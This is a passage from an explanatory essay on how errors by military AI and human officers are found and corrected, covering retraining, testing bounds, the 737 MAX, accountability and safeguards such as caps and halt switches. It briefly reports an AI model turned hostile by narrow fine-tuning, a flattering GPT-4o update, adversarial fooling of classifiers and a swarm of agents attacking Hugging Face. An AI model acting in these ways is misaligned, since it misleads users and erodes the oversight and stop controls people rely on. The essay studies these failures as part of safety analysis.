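This weakens a common objection to autonomous weapons. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, quotes the activist Liz O'Sullivan, who wrote that when someone asks a weapon why it killed a person, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". Kovite weighs that demand against the limits of human deliberation. An officer will nearly always have an answer, but it may be no more accurate than the shoppers' were.

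An officer's mistakes are easier to investigate than a model's, mainly because investigators already know a great deal about how people fail. They can ask about sleep, fear, poor light and what the officer expected to see. A model's errors can be much stranger. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 sales demonstration in which a targeting algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets, an error that an investigator would not have known to ask about.

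On the other hand, engineers can replay a machine's error. If the drone stored its images and software version, they can rerun the same night with the shadow removed, then with the clock changed, and see which change saves the tanker. Nobody can do that with an officer's memory. This is a large advantage for software, but only if someone kept the logs. Patriot's data recorder may not have been running when the battery shot down the Tornado.

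The lack of an explanation can also be a legal problem. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can do this if nobody can explain its output. Ethik und Militär's *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that it is hard to say an army has directed a weapon at a specific military objective if the weapon is significantly unreliable. That objection depends on how often the weapon errs, so better testing might answer it even if the model stays opaque.

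### Changing the behaviour

An officer who learns that the tankers under attack carry drinking water can stop attacking them immediately, and will probably apply the same reasoning to a lorry carrying milk. A language model can also respond to a clarified instruction within seconds, though not always reliably. An image classifier takes more work to correct, because engineers have to collect new examples and retrain it, and retraining adjusts weights that the model also uses to recognise other objects.

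In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, including saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. An army that retrains a model on a narrow task therefore cannot assume that only its behavior on that task will change. But the damage may be easy to undo. OpenAI researchers later restored a model harmed in this way with a few hundred good examples.

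Engineers can also restore an older version of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. The company's tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and about a day after that it had restored the earlier version for most of its hundreds of millions of users. An army could not retrain that many people in a day, or return them to how they were a week earlier.

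The best argument that machines are easier to correct than people is that a correction can reach all of them and last. Suppose an army has 2,000 targeting officers, and each has a 95% chance of absorbing new guidance about water tankers. About 100 will still get it wrong, and the army will have to repeat the guidance as officers leave and new ones arrive. A software update can reach 2,000 drones and stay in place, but a bad update can also give them all the same fault, known as a common-mode error.

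An army can also leave the software alone and change how people use it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that since the shootdowns of 2003, the US Army has required Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may still use the automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do.

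The manual rule for aircraft would not have protected the Tornado unless something had first corrected its classification, because Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Army may have narrowed the criteria since then, but the rule alone depends on the part of the system that failed.

### Three mistakes people made

Three American attacks on civilians suggest that people are not easy to correct, even in armies with long experience of the same error. People made the decision in each attack.

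The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew had associated the airliner with a military identification code, probably because an operator's equipment had picked up another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner was sending a civilian code and was climbing when crew members reported that it was descending. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the crew had unconsciously distorted the data.

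Without those tapes, investigators would have had to rely largely on honest but mistaken witnesses. Even with the tapes, the cause is not fully settled. The ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number, and the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft that was reportedly descending. Some later analysts suspect that the captain asked about the old number and received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. The inquiry's reviewers also suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so part of the proposed remedy for a human error was a change to the machine.

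On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its crew was looking for an intelligence building that the Taliban had taken. According to the military's investigation, the aircraft had left in a hurry without a list of protected sites, and its data link had failed. After it moved away from a suspected missile threat, its sensors pointed at an empty field, so the crew chose the hospital, a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. The sensors later pointed to the right building, but the crew kept the hospital as its target.

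A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had them on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Even a simple program could have compared the two sets of coordinates and raised an alarm. Hospital staff reached an American officer by telephone 12 minutes into the attack, but headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing.

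On 29 August 2021, analysts followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours because they thought its driver was preparing a bombing for Islamic State. A drone strike then killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family. Journalists later found that the supposed explosives were probably containers of water.

The Pentagon's first account of the strike was wrong. Its most senior general called the strike "righteous", and the military took 19 days to admit the mistake, after *The New York Times* had published evidence against its account. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. He recommended that strike teams include a person whose job is to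 challenge the others' assumptions.

After Kunduz, commanders told units to load no-strike information before take-off. That was a sensible fix, but it could not have saved Ahmadi, because his car wasn't on any list. People had corrected one error and then made a different one, as software engineers also do. These cases don't give a rate of human error, because nobody has counted how many wrong strikes officers prevented. But they show that people can misread correct data, give wrong explanations for their own actions and resist correction for weeks.

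### What testing can establish

An army has to check a repaired system before sending it back to war. In discussions summarised by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, panellists distinguished technical reliability from operational trust. They described reliability as a measurable property of a system under specified conditions, while trust also depends on oversight and on how well an army limits civilian harm. Testing can establish technical reliability, within limits that are easy to calculate.

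Suppose the system makes a serious error with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

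| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An army may well need the failure rate in the table's last row, below one in 10,000. In the earlier Patriot example, software that mistook one friendly track in 10,000 for a threat still shot down four friendly aircraft in a month. Showing a rate that low takes 30,000 trials without a failure, nearly three-quarters of the 41,000 flights that the coalition made in the first 30 days of the 2003 war. If the system fails once in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes around 47,000 trials. Repairing the system also creates a new one, so strictly the count starts again.

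A simulator might run 30,000 trials overnight, but the bound holds only if the trials are representative of the war. Suppose that all of them take place in clear air, but 2% of real encounters happen in dust storms, where the system fails one time in ten. More trials in clear air would not reveal these failures. They alone would make the overall failure rate 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%, or one in 500, which is 20 times the bound that the tests seemed to prove.

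Nobody can list in advance every form of distribution shift, in which a system meets conditions that differ from those it was trained on. Popular Science gives the hypothetical example of a camera trained in desert glare that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. Conditions also keep changing after the tests, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list performance drift, a gradual decline over time, among the weaknesses of AI-powered weapons. UNIDIR writes that observing a machine-learning system in many scenarios is "a long way from formal verification", which would prove that the software always meets its specification.

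An enemy makes a model's failures more frequent by finding and exploiting them. If one paint pattern in 100,000 makes a model classify a tank as an ambulance, 30,000 trials with random patterns have about a 74% chance of missing it. An enemy who finds that pattern can put it on every tank, raising the model's failure rate against those tanks from almost zero to almost 100%. Popular Science describes two harmless examples. Researchers got a Tesla to accelerate to 85 mph by putting tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and others got an image model to classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label on it.

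Armies don't test an officer 30,000 times either. They trust officers after far less testing because they assume that a new lieutenant will resemble the thousands before, and that someone who can tell a tank from an ambulance in spring can also do it in snow. Those assumptions are mostly sound for people but much less so for a trained model, so a short test is more informative about a person than about a model with the same score.

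A test also needs a pass mark. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that it should not be the error rate of the average officer, because AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures. They want armies to hold AI to the absolute limits that engineers use for other dangerous technology. For nuclear power, the risk analyst Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths per million people per year, with a design target a thousand times lower. An absolute limit makes sense for deciding whether a weapon is safe enough to field. But if an attack will happen anyway and the choice is between an officer and a model, refusing to compare them could lead an army to choose the one that kills more civilians.

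### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, show how long a correction can take even when the software is written by hand and experts find the cause quickly. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the fullest account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation.

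Boeing had given the new model larger engines, which affected how it handled in some extreme conditions. To satisfy the regulations, the company added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which was supposed to push the plane's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. But MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle sensors, and it pushed again if that sensor's reading stayed high. Boeing had specified what the software should do when a sensor reported a steep angle, which is a proxy for an actual steep angle, but had left out the case of a broken sensor.

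Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The software at first worked only at high speeds, but in 2016 the company extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail's control surface more than four times as far, according to a Bloomberg report on a government inspector general's findings (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing did not point out the change to the engineers certifying the plane at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company gave the system a less critical safety rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds.

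The pilots were therefore the backup for the single sensor, but Boeing had got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of their manuals. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling on the flight deck told the crew to cut power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report did not mention this. The next day MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times while a new crew tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A human co-pilot pushing the nose down would probably have asked much earlier why the captain kept pulling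 it up.

Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway tail control. It had already decided that a permanent fix would require a new design. Boeing told American Airlines pilots in late November that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Boeing later aimed for April 2019, while the FAA estimated July.

In the meantime, the plane kept flying. On 3 December the FAA finished a risk analysis which forecast that, without a fix, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, even with the directive in force. A rough calculation shows why officials might not have seen this as an overwhelming case for grounding the plane. The forecast assumed 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, so 15 crashes is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 jets in service by March would have flown about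 260 aircraft-years in the eight months before July, which puts the chance of a crash before the fix at about 3%.

The 3% figure depended on assuming that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Boeing's test pilot had also failed in the simulator. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes before July would be 50 times higher, or about 1.3. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate, but they were a good reason to doubt the one-in-100 assumption.

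Officials also blamed the crash mainly on the pilots. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee that the revelations about MCAS had raised no serious concerns, because the plane's design relied on pilots to intervene. In February 2019 the FAA described the accident to members of Congress as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the jets between the two crashes, all with the same rule.

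On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators in China, Britain and other countries grounded the MAX within two days, but the FAA said it had no data that justified doing so. On 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two crashes laid over each other, along with a part from the wreckage that suggested MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the plane that afternoon.

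The correction delay, from the first crash to the American grounding, was 135 days. Identifying the software's role and deciding that it needed a new design took about eight days. For most of the remaining time, the FAA could have stopped the flights but chose to rely on pilots until the fix was ready. The FAA then took until November 2020, far longer than six weeks, to clear the plane to fly again, partly because the reviews found other things to change.

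Software was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. The Indonesian inquiry listed nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), and AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the airline and its crew shared the blame. But the inquiry also criticised the use of a single sensor and the assumptions about how pilots would respond. The technical work would have been harder with a trained model than with MCAS, because engineers could read MCAS's rule, but a trained model would not have changed the decision to keep flying.

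### Who is responsible

A separate argument for leaving lethal decisions to people is that a person can be held responsible for them. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an American Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and Ramos authorised fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander, in the essay's paraphrase, "it was my decision and my responsibility".

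Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because they calculate probabilities and cannot judge intent. The story supports the point about responsibility better than the one about judgement, since an experienced officer with good information still made the wrong decision. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped.

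Responsibility matters for correction because people who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to avoid it. Software has no such reason, but the people who write its goal, approve it and deploy it in war do. It is hard to work out which of them to blame. Just Security argues that as AI systems become more complex, the responsibilities of operators, regulators and designers blur together. Holland Michel, speaking to Popular Science, asks how anyone can guarantee accountability for a failure that no existing test could have revealed.

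In practice, militaries have not held people very responsible either. The Navy punished nobody for the Vincennes, and the ship's captain later received a medal for his time in command. The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz, without criminal charges, and nobody over Kabul. In the civilian case of the 737 MAX, American prosecutors charged one individual, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

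Blame can also make errors harder to notice, because people who fear punishment may hide them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report many of their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA so that others can learn from them. In return, the pilots get some protection from penalties. An army that wants operators to report a targeting system's near misses may have to offer them similar protection.

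Other countries also care whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an AI system makes an error, such as an accidental shootdown, than after a person makes the same error, partly because they want to punish the rival for handing the decision to a machine. If governments react the same way, an army could correct its software within an hour and still face retaliation for having used it.

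Holland Michel's question has a partial answer. A commander often can't foresee how a new system will fail, but can find out before using it how closely its tests matched conditions in the war, whether it keeps logs and how quickly someone can switch it off. If the commander uses the system without asking, an inquiry can hold them responsible for that decision even if nobody can explain the model's error.

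## Ways to limit the damage

A commander can limit the damage from a wrong goal before anyone has found the mistake. The expected harm is the product of four quantities: the share of actions that are wrong, the number of actions per day, the number of days until the error is corrected, and the harm from each wrong action. Halving any one of them halves the expected harm, and halving all four cuts it to a sixteenth.

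The pace of operations and the error rate affect each other. A slower pace gives reviewers more time, which may lower the share of wrong actions. But an army that trusts its software more after an upgrade may speed up. If the upgrade halves the error rate and the army doubles the number of strikes, it will hit as many wrong targets as before.

### Checking the age and source of evidence

Software can lower the share of wrong targets by holding back any target whose evidence is too old. Suppose 1% of a country's military buildings turn civilian each year. Out of 1,000 buildings last photographed seven years ago, as the Minab school reportedly was, about 68 will have changed use. If every image is less than 90 days old, at most two or three will have.

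An age limit on target images would require the military to collect new ones more often, which can be difficult because satellites and drones are needed for other tasks and clouds can hide a town for weeks. The right limit depends on the target, since last year's picture of a bridge is probably still good, but an hour-old picture of a mobile missile launcher may be useless.

For such a rule to work, the software has to use the date of the newest evidence, not the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab record several times after an analyst flagged the changes, so the last review date could have looked reassuringly recent. Even a recent image of a building's roof may not show who is inside.

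An army can also check where its evidence came from. It should count two reports based on the same intercepted phone call as one source, and it should label reports written with AI and link them to the original intelligence. This would have made the false report about the Chinese ship easier to challenge. However, intelligence agencies have good reasons to hide their sources, and many readers don't have clearance to see the original intelligence.

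### Using AI to check AI

After the Minab strike, the American military added more AI to its targeting. Palantir worked with CENTCOM and the Pentagon office that runs Maven on dozens of upgrades, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more open-source intelligence and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

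How independent a second review is depends more on its data than on its software. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong, 30 because of outdated records and 20 because a model misread an image. A second model that catches 90% of the misreadings but relies on the same records will leave 32 wrong targets. A cruder check that uses fresh outside sources, and so catches 60% of both kinds of error, will leave 20.

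Open-source intelligence is probably the most valuable of the changes, since the school had a website. But The Yeshiva World notes that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst rejects a target and nobody fixes the record, the same building can appear again on a later target list.

A good automatic check could still save a lot of work. If it flags 40 of the 50 wrong targets and 95 of the 950 sound ones, analysts have 135 targets to examine instead of 1,000. At an hour each, that is a day's work for 17 people rather than 125. But reviewers may then approve the ten wrong targets that the check missed without examining them, because they seem to have passed an inspection. Users also have to act on the flags, which they did not do with the warnings about Minab.

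Palantir now emphasises civilian protection, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this emphasis to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Without error rates from before and after the changes to Maven, outsiders can't check whether those changes protect civilians.

A human reviewer can also lose independence from the machine. In Holbrook's drone experiments, people often dropped a correct judgement after a robot disagreed with them at random. An army could guard against this by recording the reviewer's first judgement and sending any disagreement to another person, rather than letting the reviewer change the answer. This takes staff and time, and it works only if the other person doesn't know which answer came from the machine.

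### Limits on place, time, target and number

A cap on the number of attacks a system can make without human approval limits the damage even when no one knows what is wrong with the rule it follows. The patrol drone in the opening example destroyed three water tankers. If its operator had had to approve every attack after the first, it would probably have destroyed only one. A cap would also stop the runaway exchange between two border batteries that each fire 1.5 shots for every shot they detect. With a cap of ten shots each, the exchange would end after 20 shots.

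These limits can also make a weapon less effective against real threats. If the three vehicles really had been carrying ammunition, two of them might have escaped while the operator looked at the video. An enemy who learns that a battery stops after ten shots can send ten cheap decoys before the real attack.

Limits on place, time and target type reduce the chance that a weapon following a wrong rule will encounter civilians. An anti-ship weapon confined to the open sea for one hour, for example, has few chances to hit them. In 2023 a UN group of experts that included the United States and Russia agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, though that phrase gives each government a lot of discretion.

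States have already agreed to one binding time limit on weapons. Under a 1996 protocol on landmines, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. This shortens the time in which a child might step on a mine, without requiring the mine to recognise a child.

These limits fail when conditions within them change. A road with no civilians on Monday may be full of refugees on Tuesday. A drone with jammed navigation may also leave its permitted area without detecting that it has done so. Limits on target types have the same problem as any other proxy, because a limit to "armoured vehicles" protects people only if the classifier can recognise those vehicles.

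Commanders can also reduce the harm that each wrong strike does. The United States has a version of its Hellfire missile, the R9X, with blades instead of an explosive warhead. If it hits the wrong car, it may kill the people inside but will probably spare those across the street. It is useless against a bunker, though, and a weapon that seems cleaner may tempt commanders to strike more often. Commanders can also lower the number of bystanders that an officer may kill, which needs no new technology. Israeli officers described a limit of 15 for each junior militant. Cutting it to five would have reduced the permitted bystander deaths by two-thirds without any change to Lavender.

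When there is time, a military can start with an action it can reverse, such as boarding a suspicious ship rather than sinking it.

### Granting authority in stages

An army can give software authority gradually, as it does with new officers. At first, people choose targets as before and compare their choices with the software's recommendations, which nobody acts on. The software then advises them, later acts under supervision, and acts alone only if the earlier stages went well.

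The testing bound of about 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a failure, gives a rough way to set the size of each stage. If an army will accept an expected 0.2 wrong engagements in the next stage, the number of engagements N that it allows should satisfy

N × 3/n ≤ 0.2

so N can be at most n/15. After 300 clean trials, the army could allow 20 engagements before it reviews the results. After 3,000 it could allow 200.

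This method is slow, which is a military disadvantage. The calculation also assumes that conditions in the next stage resemble those in the last, but conditions in war seldom resemble those on a test range. Strictly speaking, every significant software update restarts the count, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's instruction to field new commercial models within 30 days of release. A system that gets 30 clean trials between updates would never qualify for more than two engagements.

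### Stopping in time

Some safeguards shorten the correction delay. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Suppose 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, each take one action every five seconds. Together they take 140 actions a second, so they complete up to

140 × 35 = 4,900

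actions between the order and the stop. That is a lot of actions, but the attack went on for about two days, which is roughly 5,000 times as long as 35 seconds. For OpenAI, noticing the attack sooner would have helped far more than a faster switch.

A halt order also has to reach the weapon. OpenAI's figure is for models in its own data centres, not for a drone with its radio jammed. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons barred unmanned semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets by themselves if they lost contact. This is a sensible default, but it gives the enemy a reason to jam their communications.

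Halting launches does not stop munitions already in flight. If an army launches one cruise missile a minute and each flies for 40 minutes, 40 are in the air when someone orders a halt. Newer Tomahawks can receive a new target during flight, so planners could choose in advance an empty place to divert each missile. But a skilled enemy might also be able to divert missiles through the same datalink.

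An automatic pause doesn't wait for someone to give the order, as with the five-second trading halt that ended the worst of the 2010 flash crash. A targeting staff could recheck a random sample of each day's list before any strike and stop the list if too many entries are wrong. Suppose 5% are normally wrong, but a fault raises this to 20%:

| Targets rechecked per day | Wrong targets that trigger a pause | Chance of a needless pause on a normal day | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
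|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 7.5% | 79% |
| 100 | 12 | 0.4% | 99% |

With the small sample, the staff would pause needlessly about one day in 13, and commanders would soon want to turn the rule off. The larger sample is much better on both counts but needs 100 analyst-hours a day if each check takes an hour. Neither sample helps if the people rechecking use the same outdated records. An enemy who discovers the rule could also set out decoys to trigger a pause.

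Someone has to be responsible for the decision to stop, as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading showed. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the American military has no general rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, pausing all strikes for one day would delay about 340 of them, but a pause could cover only the targets that share a fault. After Minab, for example, CENTCOM could have paused strikes on buildings whose newest image was several years old and continued to strike missile launchers that it could see.

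### What changed in Patriot

The restrictions on Patriot after 2003 show several of these safeguards in use. Keeping launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss lowered the rate of fire by adding a human step, but by Hawley's account, one misunderstood order removed that step for every launcher at once. The Air Force later required its own controllers to approve each shot, which caused delays but gave crews a second opinion from people who could see more of the airspace.

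The lasting change was to divide authority by target type. The automatic mode is now reserved for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, which people are too slow to engage, while humans judge the other targets, which are more likely to be friendly. This safeguard depends on the computer classifying each object correctly.

The Army also gave battalion headquarters satellite radios, so that a battery would be less isolated, and worked on the software that classifies tracks. The American military scheduled its switch from the unreliable Mode 4 identification signal to the newer Mode 5 for July 2020, 17 years after the shootdowns. Accident counts can't show how well these measures work overall, because two fratricides are too few to serve as a baseline.

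### American rules in December 2026

Directive 3000.09, still the main American rule on autonomous weapons, does not ban them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems must also complete engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for more input.

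The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially. This is a good rule for trained systems because retraining can unintentionally change their behaviour, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial.

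It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy secretary can also waive most of it for "urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

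On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. CSIS wants the update to treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system itself, which would bring systems like Maven under rules that mostly don't cover them now.

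Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked what would make up for any shortening of tests (Gallego, 2026). The questions his office listed include whether the Pentagon has studied how an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would withdraw the use of their bases and airspace. An army that counts only deaths will underestimate the harm from such an accident because it leaves out this loss of access.

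The Pentagon has cut the staff who would find errors before a war. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that independently tests weapons to shrink from 94 people to 46, and the latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. He had also cut the civilian-protection office by about 90%. He said the testing office duplicated work done elsewhere in the military. But the services that do the other testing also want the weapons, so their tests are less independent.

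The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write more of these safeguards into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June, would require autonomous systems to have a means of termination and a fail-safe for manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and require the shrunken testing office to check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

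### The UN talks and the nuclear statement

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the landmine rule. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new law.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states pushed for new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The talks collapsed early on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

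The Guardian attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. On paper, the new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which was only for "elements of an instrument".

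The Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons. A treaty from them would probably have done little about the target lists in Gaza and Iran, because officers formally approved the targets from Lavender and Maven.

Nuclear weapons are the one area where the United States and China have stated the same position. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. The statement isn't binding and has no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep full control and still launch because of a false warning from software, the kind of error Petrov caught in 1983.

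The Senate committee's draft would turn the American half of this promise into law by forbidding AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit how a military uses its software. Anthropic, whose Claude model is built into Maven, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR*, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

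Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day become critical to national defence, but that today's leading models were not reliable enough to power them. The company offered to help with research to improve reliability. On that view, the limit is temporary and should end once tests show that the models are reliable enough.

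The Pentagon argued that the law and the military's own rules already govern the use of force, and that a company should not add a veto. It also said Anthropic's limits created unacceptable operational uncertainty, according to *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026). That worry is reasonable, because a commander can't plan around software that may refuse a task or become unavailable mid-battle. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to write contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

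Besides ending the contract, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and amounted to "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

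But on 25 September, in the latest ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). This court doesn't hear appeals from California, so it did not directly overturn Lin's decision.

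Anthropic's argument depends on how often Claude would fail in a weapon, but neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published a failure rate. The Pentagon's argument depends on its own reviews and tests being strict enough to replace Anthropic's limit, but it is cutting the office that does the testing. Anthropic's limit was also narrower than the publicity made it seem, since it allowed Claude to suggest 1,000 targets for people to approve on the first day of the Iran war.

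### The argument from speed

Every safeguard so far takes time, money or firepower, and an enemy may be less careful. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" as a response to a fast-moving threat. An army that waits while the enemy shoots loses soldiers, and the civilians they are defending may die too.

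Some weapons have to fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying five metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in just over 90 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together and an officer takes ten seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes too late. The officer has to give permission in advance for a type of target, a direction and a period, as an Aegis crew can.

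That arrangement is both fast and limited, so the choice between speed and limits is often less stark than the argument implies. The limits also interfere least where speed matters most, because incoming missiles fly in ways that few civilian objects do and a ship's crew can switch off the automatic mode once the attack ends.

The argument for speed is much weaker for attacks on buildings. Hitting a barracks at noon rather than at 4 p.m. seldom decides a war, although it can matter if the troops are about to leave. Wrong strikes also waste the firepower that speed was supposed to provide. An army that strikes 1,000 targets a day and gets 5% of them wrong fires at least 50 munitions a day at the wrong places.

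Errors can cost an army its speed as well. Patriot's crews lost their freedom to fire, which a more cautious system might have kept.

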